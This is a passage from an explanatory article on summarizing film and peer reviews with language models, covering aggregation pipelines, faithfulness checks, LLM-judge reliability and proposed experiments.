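Rotten Tomatoes staff called the film "overly complex", and GPT-5, when given the reviews directly, wrote that critics found the nested stories confusing. "Disjointed" and "incoherent" were therefore reasonable guesses, since a plot with too much in it may be incoherent, but "thin" was a poor guess because it implies that the plot has too little in it.

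Besides the praise for Jeremy Irons, the five summaries leave out the film's subject, literary plagiarism, which GPT-5 explained when it read the reviews directly. Nothing in them would identify the film. Seven aspects with two possible values each allow only 128 combinations, but the evaluation covered 914 films. Unless ties were very common, many films must have had identical values, so the model had no basis for describing them differently.

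The model can also add claims when it joins the sentences. Llama 3.2 3B wrote that *The Words* falls short "due to" its plot, script and pacing. The merged values include unfavourable verdicts on all three and on the film's overall success, but nothing that links them as cause and effect. The example in the second prompt encourages such additions. In the example's input, the script lacks depth and coherence. The sample answer softens this to "occasionally" and adds an "emotional foundation" that isn't in the input.

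Some of the wording may also come from the examples. They call the pacing "uneven" and the visuals "striking", and Llama 3.2 3B used both words about *The Words*. These are stock phrases, so the match could be a coincidence. But examples can make a model's text less faithful to its data, as Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) found in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, when they asked fairly small models to describe tables. With five examples in the prompt instead of none, the model LLaDA's score for similarity to human-written descriptions rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but its score for how well the table supported the text fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Larger models may be less affected, but the sample answer in a prompt should still follow entirely from the sample input.

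### Passing on the reasons

The obvious remedy is to send the writing model the critics' reasons and quotations along with their verdicts. If a critic's record includes "runs out of ideas" and the sentence it came from, the model doesn't need to invent a complaint. The aggregate also needs a short factual description of the film, because the fact that its story is about plagiarism is not an opinion and wouldn't be recorded as a stance on any aspect.

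However, the reasons need summarising too. Suppose that 30 of a film's 94 reviews criticise the plot, each giving a reason, and a short summary has room for only one or two of those reasons. If the writing model receives all 30 and has to select from them, aggregation is again happening during generation, on a smaller scale. The model may select the most vivid quotation, which could make one critic's complaint look as if all 30 shared it, even though the number who disliked the plot is already fixed.

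A program can make this choice by a fixed rule instead. For example, it could group similar reasons, count each group, and pass on the most common reason on each side with its count and one quotation. If the aggregate includes the count that eleven of the thirty critics found the twists predictable, little is left to the writing model's discretion. Someone still has to judge whether "thin" and "underdeveloped" are the same complaint, but people can inspect the groups before the writing starts.

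A rule that keeps only common reasons will drop rare ones, such as welcoming tariffs because they restart conversations about race. To include them, the organisers of a consultation could reserve space for one uncommon reason on each side.

### Templates, gaps and free prose

The writing method determines how much freedom the model has:

| Method | What the model decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
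| Template with slots for numbers and aspects | Nothing | Repetitive text, and a rule needed for every case |
| Partly written text with gaps, as in Nutribullets Hybrid | The words in the gaps | The existing text shapes the whole summary |
| Free prose | Order, emphasis and wording | Added reasons and changes of strength |

Templates used to take a lot of work, but language models can now write the code. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had a group of model-based agents write Python programs that turn facts such as "Chopin, birthplace, Poland" into sentences. The finished programs run without a language model. Six specialists then examined 100 texts from the programs that GPT-4.1 had written and 100 that Llama 3.3 70B had written directly:

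| Share of texts with | GPT-4.1's programs | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts | 0% | 5% |
| Minor inventions, such as misspelt names | 0% | 7% |
| Missing facts | 6% | 6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical language | 19% | 22% |

The programs were more accurate and, surprisingly, no less fluent. However, an automatic judge rated Llama's texts as slightly more grammatical on the same test set, and the gap was 20 to 30 percentage points on three others. The judge was also Llama 3.3, so it may have been biased towards its own writing, but the programs did have trouble with unfamiliar date formats in those three sets.

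Rules also make the text easy to trace and correct. When Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in a text, two software engineers found the line of code that produced it in about ten seconds on average. They fixed nearly every omission within five minutes. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) describe a simpler version of the approach in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*. It scored better on text quality than the same language model writing directly.

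Models have since become more reliable at writing free prose. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models by having them write up one to nine facts at a time in four languages. Another model, Kimi K3, scored the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and the best three models averaged between 4.90 and 4.96. The two largest models added unsupported information to fewer than 1% of their texts, compared with roughly 4% to 13% for the smallest models.

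Faithfulness generally fell as the number of facts rose. Counting the critics for, against and silent on each of seven aspects gives 21 numbers, so it may be safer to write about one or two aspects at a time.

Kochelka and colleagues also tested whether models would "correct" input that conflicted with their training data. A model summarising reviews might do this if the aggregate showed that most critics disliked a film that its training data described as a classic. Llama 4 Scout changed the date of a battle from 2013, the year in its input, to the historically accurate 1620. But false facts in the input lowered the average score by only 0.05 points, so the models mostly wrote what the input contained.

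Good models can therefore restate facts reliably. The summaries of *The Words* probably contained invented reasons mainly because the prompt asked for more than the data contained.

### Putting numbers into words

Writers often replace a number with a word such as "most", and models may not use these words as people do. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 squares and circles. Each person and model estimated the share of squares and completed a sentence with "a few", "some", "many" or "most". People's use of "most" peaked when they judged the share to be between 91% and 100%. The models typically used it between 51% and 70%, and GPT-4o sometimes used it for less than half.

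The four options did not include "nearly all", which may have pushed people's use of "most" upwards, but the models had the same options. GPT-4o is also an old model, and describing a picture is harder than reading a count from a table. Still, "most critics like the plot" is true of a six-to-four split, and a reader may imagine something closer to nine to one.

People also differ in what they take quantifiers to mean, so no table of words and percentages will suit every reader. In *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024) found four groups of people who matched words such as "few", "many" and "most" to different ranges of numbers. In *VAQUUM* (2025), 203 people rated how accurately sentences such as "There are many apples in the image" described photographs. The number of objects was only moderately correlated with the ratings for "many" (0.38), and less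 so with those for "some".

The safest solution is to print the number. "Six of the ten critics" is barely longer than "most critics", and better than "60% of critics", which doesn't show how few critics there were. But exact numbers can mislead when the extraction is unreliable. If the corrected share of favourable reviews is 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52%, "42 of the 94 critics" is far too precise. "Probably a little under half" is more accurate, but the aggregate has to include the interval to support that wording.

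### Writing up the ten critics

Suppose that the aggregate for the ten critics includes the most common reason on each side, with the number of critics who gave it:

| Aspect | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Performances | 9 (the lead actor, 5) | 1 (no reason given) |
| Plot | 6 (the final twist, 4) | 4 (runs out of ideas, 3) |
| Pacing | 5 (gives each scene time, 3) | 5 (too slow, 4) |

A template could produce this:

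> Performances: 9 critics for, 1 against. Plot: 6 for, 4 against. Pacing: 5 for, 5 against.

A model writing freely could produce this:

> Nine of the ten critics praise the performances, and five single out the lead actor. Six like the plot, mostly for its final twist, but three of the other four say it runs out of ideas. Four critics find the pacing too slow, while three like the time it gives each scene.

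Every claim in the longer version comes from the table, but small changes in wording could make it misleading. "Only four critics dislike the plot" would make the minority sound negligible, and "the plot runs out of ideas" would turn three critics' opinion into a fact. "The film's detractors" would wrongly imply that the same people disliked the plot and the pacing.

The consensus statements on Rotten Tomatoes average 23 words, which leaves no room for the reasons. The numbers still fit:

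> Nine of the ten critics praise the performances and six like the plot, but they split evenly over the pacing.

### Checking the summary against the aggregate

Because the aggregate exists separately from the summary, a program can compare the two before anyone reads the text:

1. A model reads the finished summary without seeing the aggregate. It extracts each claim's aspect, stance, reason and number of critics.
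2. A program converts words such as "most" into ranges, using a table that the designers have fixed in advance.
3. The program compares the claims with the aggregate and lists anything missing, added or wrong.
4. If it finds a mismatch, the writing model receives the list and tries again. After two failures, say, the system prints the template version or withholds the summary until a person has reviewed it.

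DeYoung and colleagues' method of choosing among several drafts could replace the rewriting, if one of the drafts passes.

The check would reject the smoothed summary of the ten critics, "Superb performances and a satisfying plot carry this drama past its uneven pacing":

| Claim | Aggregate | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The performances are superb | 9–1 | One critic missing |
| The plot is satisfying | 6–4 | Four critics missing |
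| The pacing is uneven | 5–5 | A split between critics presented as a property of the film |
| The strengths outweigh the pacing | No record | Impossible to check |

Leaving out one critic in ten may be acceptable, so the check needs a tolerance. *SelfReflect* (2025), which concerns whether models can describe the range of answers they might give, includes a measure that could be adapted. A model splits a summary into mutually exclusive statements and estimates the share that the text implies for each. The score is the distance between those shares and the real ones. For an aspect with two stances, this can be the difference in the favourable share. "The plot is satisfying" implies 100% approval when the real figure is 60%, so the distance is 0.4. The distance for the performances is 0.1. A tolerance of 0.15 would allow the sentence about the performances and reject the one about the plot.

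Comparing the summary with the reviews instead of the counts would not reveal this problem. *Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* (2025) includes an evaluation prompt that has a model estimate what percentage of a summary's opinions the source reviews clearly support. "The plot is satisfying" would pass because six reviews support it. Detectors of unsupported content also have trouble with such claims. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) lists changes to a claim's strength, scope or certainty among the kinds of error they miss.

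An invented reason needs its own label, because the aggregate may neither support nor contradict it. The judging prompt in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) separates facts that contradict the data from facts that are "not checkable". A complaint that the script lacks depth could not be checked against "script: 0", so the system should remove it even if it is true.

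The second step uses a fixed table because a model's reading of quantity words can depend on its settings. Most people take "some critics praise the visuals" to mean that not all of them do. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Entertain, then Cancel* that longer reasoning made 30 of 40 open models more likely to take "some", "or" or both literally, so that "some" could include "all". GPT-5 inferred "not all" about 21 percentage points less often at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, although DeepSeek-V4 moved in the opposite direction. If all ten critics praised the visuals, a model that reasons at length might therefore accept a summary that says "some" did, and readers would wrongly infer that the critics disagreed.

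The choice of checking model also matters. On texts that Kochelka and colleagues held out while developing their judging prompt, Kimi K3 matched the human annotators' faithfulness score exactly 71% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 48%. DeepSeek also made the effect of false facts look more than three times as large. Designers can test a checker by planting errors, for instance changing "six" to "eight" in a hundred correct summaries. They should count both the errors it catches and the correct summaries it rejects.

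When the same model writes a summary and checks it, the check can miss a mistake. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models a probability, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number the word represented. Most models were reasonably consistent, though a few did no better than chance. The same test would work for a phrase like "most critics", but it only compares a model with itself. A model that uses "most" for 55% and reads it back as 55% would pass, even if readers take the word to mean 90%.

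Using the same extraction model on both the reviews and the summary creates a similar problem. If the model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise, the aggregate includes one favourable critic too many. The summary repeats the wrong number, the model extracts it, and the check finds a match. The check can also miss invented claims about aspects that aren't on the list. If the list omits sound and the writing model invents a complaint about muffled dialogue, the extraction model may not record the complaint, so the program has nothing to compare.

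A different model that can name aspects freely would catch some of these inventions. It could not catch the error caused by the sarcastic review, because the summary matches the aggregate and the aggregate is wrong. People have to read a sample of summaries alongside the original reviews to find errors like that.

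## Testing whether the separation improved the summary

A summary can match its aggregate exactly and still be worse than one a model wrote directly from the reviews, so researchers have to compare the finished texts to learn whether the separation helped. Aghaebe and colleagues did this for film reviews, and other researchers have done it for academic peer reviews.

### The experiment on film reviews

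Aghaebe and colleagues used 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. At about 21 words per review, a model that read all the reviews of one film took in roughly 2,000 words. Five models wrote summaries: GPT-5, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 14B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The experiment compared four methods:

- **Fusion-of-N:** the model reads all the reviews and writes the summary in one step.
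- **QA prompting:** the model answers questions about the reviews before it summarises them. GPT-5 did not take part in this one.
- **Belief merging:** the model writes from the film's seven merged values and never sees the reviews.
- **Belief merging with fusion:** the model writes from the same values, but with a final prompt modelled on Fusion-of-N.

The two baselines come from methods with other purposes. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) generate several answers to one request, usually five, and have a strong model write a new answer from the best parts. Aghaebe and colleagues treat each review as one of the answers, although a review is not an attempt at a summary. They prompt the model for a neutral summary that reflects the full range of opinions, rather than one made from the best parts, which would represent opinions poorly. Despite its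 name, this baseline is an ordinary single prompt, so it is a reasonable test of generation-time aggregation.

The example in that prompt is less helpful. It contains nine reviews of a Percy Jackson film, three of them plainly critical, followed by a one-sentence summary that is favourable overall and mentions no disagreement. A model that copied the example closely would smooth over differences of opinion.

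QA prompting is a weaker baseline. In *QA-prompting*, Sinha (2025) designed it mainly to stop models from neglecting the middle of a long text. Its ten candidate questions cover things such as the main topic, key points and overall tone, but none is about whether sources disagree. Sinha judged the results by their similarity to reference summaries.

GPT-4.1 scored the summaries. For each one, it received the reviews and the list of seven aspects, with instructions to extract between eight and twenty distinct opinions and check whether the summary covered, distorted or omitted them. It then gave a score from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria:

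- **Coverage:** does the summary include the important opinions?
- **Polarity:** does it keep praise as praise and criticism as criticism?
- **Contrast:** does it express disagreements between reviewers?
- **Prevalence:** does it avoid implying a consensus or exaggerating a minority?
- **Groundedness:** do the reviews support everything in it?

In this table, the score before each arrow is for the single prompt (Fusion-of-N) and the one after it is for belief merging:

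| Writing model | Coverage | Polarity | Contrast | Prevalence | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 → 6.88 | 7.06 → 7.60 | 6.66 → 5.13 | 6.83 → 6.23 | 8.11 → 8.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 → 6.89 | 1.45 → 6.88 | 1.18 → 6.42 | 1.31 → 6.62 | 2.16 → 7.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 → 7.21 | 3.81 → 7.23 | 3.25 → 6.79 | 3.52 → 6.96 | 4.96 → 8.31 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 → 7.03 | 7.12 → 7.06 | 6.68 → 6.63 | 6.87 → 6.80 | 8.19 → 8.17 |
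| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 → 7.13 | 7.30 → 7.18 | 6.36 → 6.71 | 6.67 → 6.93 | 8.73 → 8.20 |

The two Llama models improved a lot. Qwen3 4B barely changed, and Qwen3 14B gained a little on contrast and prevalence but lost about half a point on groundedness. GPT-5 improved at preserving whether opinions were positive or negative and at staying within the reviews, but got worse on contrast and prevalence, the two criteria closest to the purpose of the method. QA prompting did badly with all four models that used it, scoring between 1.95 and 2.78 on contrast.

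Adding the fusion prompt to belief merging changed no score by more than 0.22. This is the only comparison in the experiment that varies a single stage, since the records and the merged values stay the same. It suggests that the wording of the final prompt matters little once the aggregate is fixed.

Aghaebe and colleagues also compared the summaries with the short consensus written by Rotten Tomatoes staff. One measure, BARTScore, estimates how probable the staff's text is given the model's summary, and scores closer to zero are better. GPT-5's score fell from −3.32 with the single prompt to −4.44 with belief merging, and the scores of both Qwen models also fell. This is probably because the merged values leave out what a film is about and what critics particularly liked or disliked, which makes the staff's wording hard to predict from the summaries.

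### Whether structure replaced model size

Aghaebe and colleagues' scores follow model family more closely than model size, which casts doubt on their conclusion that structured aggregation can substitute for a larger model. Qwen3 4B is half the size of Llama 3.1 8B, yet it scored 7.09 on coverage from the raw reviews, slightly above GPT-5. The pipeline was therefore not making up for a lack of capacity in that model.

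Some of the Llama models' low scores also came from outputs that were not summaries. For the film *The Words*, the 8B model produced instructions for generating code, and the 3B model produced fragments of code with instructions for writing a summary. Aghaebe and colleagues label both as task failures but do not report how many occurred across the 914 films. If failed outputs scored 0 and working summaries scored 7, the 3B model's average of 1.45 would mean that about 80% of its outputs had failed, and the 8B model's average of 3.84 would mean that about 45% had.

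A model that writes code instead of a summary hasn't aggregated anything, so this failure isn't evidence that it aggregates badly. A clearer prompt or a second attempt might have fixed it. With QA prompting, the same 3B model scored 4.30 on coverage, so it could produce relevant text from the reviews. But it scored only 1.95 on contrast, so getting it to write a summary would not have been enough.

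The pipeline also uses Qwen2.5 72B for extraction, so the comparison for Llama 3.2 3B is between the small model working alone and the same model working from information extracted by a model 24 times its size. To show that the structure matters, the experiment would need a version in which the 72B model reads the reviews and writes the summary itself. If that summary were just as good, the simplest advice would be to use the larger model on its own.

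The experiment also never gave a writing model the extracted records and asked it to combine them. Belief merging differs from the single prompt in three ways: a different model reads the reviews, a rule combines the opinions, and the writer works from seven values instead of 2,000 words. Any of these could explain the Llama models' gains. The last might be enough by itself, since turning seven values into a paragraph is easy.

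Aghaebe and colleagues read the summaries of 50 films and found the same pattern that GPT-4.1 had found. Belief merging made the Llama models' summaries more complete and balanced, whereas GPT-5 already distinguished majority and minority views when it read the reviews directly. Their reading is useful evidence that the Llama models' failures were real. However, they were checking their own method, and they chose films on which the models' scores clearly differed. They also describe the results without counting them, so we can't tell from their reading how large the improvement is on a typical film.

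### High contrast scores without disagreement in the input

Four of the five models scored between 6.4 and 6.8 on contrast when they wrote from merged values. This is odd, because the merging rule amounts to a majority vote on each aspect, so the values include disagreement only when critics tie. Ties can't explain much, because even if critics are equally likely to like or dislike a film's plot, 30 of them will tie only about 14% of the time.

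One possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 gave credit for contrast between aspects of a film. Qwen3 4B's summary of *The Words* praises the themes, visuals and performances "but" criticises the plot, writing and pacing, and it mentions no disagreement between critics. Aghaebe and colleagues' note on this summary is "Clear contrast". The judging prompt correctly gives the example of "some reviewers praising an aspect while others criticize it", but a model could easily mistake contrast between aspects for disagreement between critics, as the note appears to.

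Another explanation is that many films had little disagreement for the judge to find. In about 60% of the films, critics did not openly oppose each other on any aspect. The prompt has no instructions for scoring contrast when there is none to report, and the published averages combine these films with the contested ones. Reporting scores for the 366 most divided films separately would help test this explanation.

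GPT-5's results look more like what the merged values should produce. A model that states seven verdicts accurately and adds nothing should score well on polarity and groundedness and badly on contrast, and GPT-5's scores moved in those directions. It may have followed its input more strictly than the other models did, although its contrast score of 5.13 is still high for a summary written from input that contains no disagreement.

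The groundedness scores need similar caution. The merged values contain no reasons, so the models invented some. But with 94 reviews, somebody probably called the plot "thin" or the pacing "uneven", so an invented complaint can pass a check for support in the reviews.

### How far to trust the five criteria

A judge can also give similar scores on different criteria because it has formed one general impression, which psychologists call a halo effect. The film results are consistent with this. Across all four methods, the average scores for coverage and polarity differ by no more than 0.05 in 12 of the 19 combinations of method and model. The two criteria are related, since an omitted opinion can't keep its polarity, but their scores should not be almost identical.

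GPT-4.1 gave all five scores in one response, which makes a halo effect more likely. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark student essays and found that sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. It remains unclear whether models are more prone to it than trained people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements as its main method for the same reason. Even with separate calls, a model may misapply a criterion. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes evidence that models often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

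The absolute scores mean little by themselves. In Sunkavalli's study, two models differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 in how harshly they marked the same essays, even though all the models' marks correlated about equally well with human marks. Another judge might have given a 5 or a 9 where GPT-4.1 gave a 7. Comparing methods under one judge avoids that problem, unless the judge's scores are biased towards one method's style.

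Averaging over hundreds of films helps in a similar way, because random errors largely cancel out. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the specially trained judge agreed only moderately with people about individual summaries, but its ranking of five summarising models correlated with the human ranking at 0.70. This suggests that a judge can compare systems fairly well even if it is mediocre at assessing single texts. But averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time, such as mistaking contrast between aspects for disagreement.

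### The same idea in peer review

Academic conferences provide another test. Several reviewers assess a paper, and a senior reviewer then writes a meta-review, which sums up their views and justifies accepting or rejecting the paper. Li, Lau and Hovy (2024), in *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation*, split this job into five steps:

1. Extract each judgement from the reviews and the discussion with the paper's authors.
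2. Label its topic (such as novelty or clarity), how positive or negative it is, and how convincing it is.
3. Group the judgements by topic.
4. Write a short summary for each topic.
5. Write the meta-review from those summaries.

They tested the five steps on 500 papers in two ways. The first used a single prompt that described all the steps, and the second used a pipeline with a separate prompt for each step. They compared both with a plain request for a meta-review.

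FusionEval and FacetEval both measure whether the sentiment of a generated meta-review is right. FusionEval is the percentage of its judgements whose sentiment matches what GPT-4 predicts from the reviewers' judgements on the same topic. FacetEval compares its pattern of sentiment across topics with that of the human-written meta-review, and a score of 100 is a perfect match.

| Model and measure | Plain prompt | Five steps in one prompt | Separate prompts |
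|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, FusionEval | 50.1 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3.5, FusionEval | 48.4 | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B, FusionEval | 46.9 | 50.2 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA2 70B, FusionEval | 47.4 | 50.2 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4, FacetEval | 35.4 | 42.0 | 42.4 |
| GPT-3.5, FacetEval | 38.4 | 39.9 | 39.5 |
| LLaMA2 7B, FacetEval | 35.9 | 38.1 | 38.4 |
| LLaMA2 70B, FacetEval | 35.9 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

Describing the steps improved every model's FusionEval score, and separating them improved scores further. But GPT-4 extracted the judgements for this measure and also carried out the first two steps of the pipeline for every model. The pipeline may therefore score well partly because it and the measure both rely on GPT-4's interpretation of the reviews. FusionEval also doesn't penalise omissions, even of a whole topic.

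FacetEval uses the human meta-review as its standard, although GPT-4 labels the sentiment. On this measure, nearly all the improvement came from describing the steps, and splitting them into separate prompts changed the scores by less than half a point. This suggests that a good procedure helped the models about as much in one call as in several.

GPT-4 did every step in all three versions, so its gains can't be attributed to a stronger model doing the reading. It gained more on both measures than the LLaMA models did, so in this study the structure did not mainly compensate for weak models. However, none of the versions used a stated rule to combine the judgements. A model weighed the reviewers' judgements while writing the summary for each topic, so the study tests the value of intermediate steps more than the value of separate aggregation.

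Human judges gave little further support. Three PhD students compared LLaMA2 70B's meta-reviews for 30 papers and preferred the five-step prompt to the plain one for 16 of them. With so few papers, the true preference rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The students also preferred GPT-4's five-step meta-reviews to human-written ones for 22 of 30 papers, but the models' texts were much longer and more detailed. They did not judge the pipeline with separate prompts.

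Peer reviews also differ from film reviews in that the best meta-review may go against the majority. In Li and colleagues' data, 23.7% of acceptance decisions went against the majority of the reviewers' ratings. In one case, reviewers thought a paper lacked novelty, but its authors argued that their combination of existing methods was new, and the meta-reviewer agreed. In such a case, a majority rule would summarise the reviewers' opinions correctly but produce the wrong meta-review.

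### Tests on newer models

Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, ran the sentiment consolidation method on newer models and compared it with several alternatives. They scored the meta-reviews mainly with ROUGE, which measures how many words or phrases a text shares with a reference. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, which count single words:

| Method | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
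| Repeated revision with a checklist (CGI²) | 26.91 | 27.38 |
| Detailed prompt (TELeR, level 3) | 23.97 | 23.53 |
| More detailed prompt (TELeR, level 4) | 21.12 | 21.29 |
| Sentiment consolidation | 22.57 | 24.78 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 27.90 | 28.58 |

Sentiment consolidation trailed the checklist method on both models. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, because consolidation did poorly on ROUGE there too. With GPT-4, it scored 24.91 on ROUGE-1, below the plain prompt's 27.16, although it did better on sentiment. The table doesn't include a plain prompt, so it can't show whether consolidation still beats one on newer models.

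Wang and colleagues' method extracts opinions by topic and uses a model to rate how specific and well supported each one is. Where reviewers conflict, opinions rated below a threshold lose up to half their weight, before an adjustment for the quality of the whole review. The method therefore weighs the evidence separately from the writing, but the writing model still receives the weighted opinions and combines them itself.

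They also report better results from human evaluators, with larger gains where reviewers conflict most. However, the weights depend on judging how convincingly reviewers justified their opinions, which is difficult. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate this, its agreement with people was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people agreed with each other at only about 0.4. Newer models may do better, but someone should check their ratings against people's before using them as weights.

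Peer review is a good place for further tests because conflicting opinions are common. Wang and colleagues found both positive and negative opinions about the importance of the work for 65% of papers, and about its novelty for 54%. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that when reviewers fundamentally disagree, language models often write diluted compromises instead of taking a defensible position.

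### Changing one stage at a time

A better experiment would hold most of the process fixed and change one part. Suppose that Llama 3.2 3B is the writer and a 72B model does the extraction. These versions would separate the explanations that the film experiment mixed together:

| Version | What the writer receives | What combines the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | All the reviews | The 3B writer |
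| Records | The 72B model's opinion records | The 3B writer |
| Counts | Numbers for, against and silent on each aspect | A program |
| Merged values | One verdict for each aspect | A program |
| Hand-labelled counts | The same numbers, from human labels | A program |
| Large model alone | All the reviews | The 72B model, which also writes |

All the versions need the same word limit and the same short description of the film. If the records include critics' reasons, the counts and merged values should come with the most common reasons, or the records would have an advantage simply because they contain more detail. The writer must not receive the reviews when working from an aggregate. In a related setup by Huang and colleagues, the model that revised the summary received both the opinion counts and the original reviews, so it was impossible to tell from its text which it had relied on.

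Each comparison then has a fairly clear meaning:

| If this version does better | Than this one | The result suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Reviews | The small model had trouble reading the reviews |
| Counts | Records | A stated rule combines opinions better than the writer does |
| Counts | Merged values | The writer can use the proportions that merging removes |
| Hand-labelled counts | Counts | Extraction errors are damaging the summary |
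| Counts | Large model alone | The pipeline adds something beyond the larger model's ability |

The comparison between records and counts matters most, because only the method of combining changes. If the two do equally well, the rule has not improved the summary, though people could still inspect and dispute the rule. If the records also do no better than the reviews, extraction adds work without improving quality. Repeating the comparisons with GPT-5 as the writer would show whether any benefit disappears with a stronger model.

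### Shuffling the reviews and shifting the split

The order of the reviews should not affect the summary. Researchers could test this by summarising each film 20 times with the reviews shuffled each time and 20 times with their order fixed. The fixed-order runs are needed because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the majority opinion of the plot reported in the summaries changes more often when the reviews are shuffled, their order is affecting the result. Khairi and colleagues found a slight preference for candidates that came first, so some effect is plausible with a single prompt.

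If a model extracts the opinions from one review at a time and a program counts them, the order of the reviews can't affect the aggregate. Any remaining variation comes from randomness in extraction or writing. Researchers can tell these apart by rerunning only the writing step on one saved aggregate.

A summary should also change when the balance of opinion does. DeYoung and colleagues tested this for overall sentiment by deleting reviews, but the same idea works for a single aspect. Researchers could write 100 reviews of an invented film, so that no model has learned its reputation, and edit only the remarks about the plot. People who have not seen the reviews would then read each summary and estimate how many critics liked the plot:

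| Critics for and against the plot | Merged value | Estimate from an accurate summary |
|---|---|---|
| 45–55 | 0 | 45% |
| 55–45 | 1 | 55% |
| 95–5 | 1 | 95% |

If readers' average estimate rises from 55% to 95% between the last two sets, the summary has conveyed the whole change, while a rise from 65% to 85% means it has conveyed half. With merged values, the writer receives the same input for both sets, so the estimates can differ only by chance. But a shift of ten critics, from 55–45 to 45–55, reverses the merged verdict. A version based on counts should avoid both problems, and if it doesn't, the writer isn't using the counts.

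Researchers could use the same reviews to test the judge. They could take one summary that calls the plot "engaging" and have the judge score it against the 55–45 reviews and again against the 95–5 reviews. The prevalence score should be clearly higher with the 95–5 reviews. If it isn't, the criterion is not measuring prevalence, and the scores of 6.2 to 7.0 in the film experiment are weak evidence about prevalence. A similar check for contrast would use reviews that split over the plot and compare the judge's scores for "strong acting but a weak plot" and "critics split over the plot".

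### Tracing a minority view

Four of the five summaries of *The Words* written from merged values present the film's themes as a strength, but the summaries that GPT-5 and Qwen3 4B wrote directly from the reviews describe the themes as thin or superficial. The extraction model may have misread the reviews, a narrow majority may have become a favourable verdict, or the direct summaries may have exaggerated a minority's complaint. It helps to follow an opinion through the stages because the finished summaries alone can't show which of these happened.

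Planting a known opinion avoids this uncertainty. Researchers could add five reviews to a set of 95, each complaining in different words that the dialogue is inaudible, and then check the records, the aggregate and the summary. Suppose that they do this for 100 films:

| Stage | Films in which the complaint is still present | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 100 | – |
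| Records | 90 | 90% |
| Aggregate | 60 | 67% |
| Summary | 48 | 80% |

In this invented result, aggregation loses the most complaints, so lowering a cut-off or changing the aggregation rule would help more than buying a better writing model. If most of the complaints were missing from the extracted records, the list of aspects or the extraction prompt would need to change. If they reached the aggregate but not the summary, the problem would be in the writing prompt.

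A single prompt has no intermediate stages to check, but researchers can count how many of its summaries mention the complaint. If 55 do, the single prompt has preserved the minority view better than the pipeline, even though the pipeline's losses are easier to find and fix. The experiment should also include films without the planted reviews, to check whether a model's summaries criticise the sound anyway. Varying the size of the group from one critic to twenty would show how many critics must make the complaint before each method starts to include it.

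Human judges who don't know which method produced which text should assess at least part of the results. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) provides a usable procedure. People list the distinct positive and negative opinions in the reviews, then calculate what share of each group the summary mentions. A summary that includes 80% of the negative opinions and 50% of the positive ones leans negative. This procedure gives a complaint the same weight whether one reviewer makes it or forty do, so it needs to be combined with readers' estimates of how many critics hold each view.

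Asking people which summary they prefer is a weaker test, because they may choose the longer or more fluent one. Detecting a small difference also takes many comparisons. If people preferred one method in 53% of 300 comparisons, the true figure could be from about 48% to 59%, a range that includes 50%, meaning no preference.
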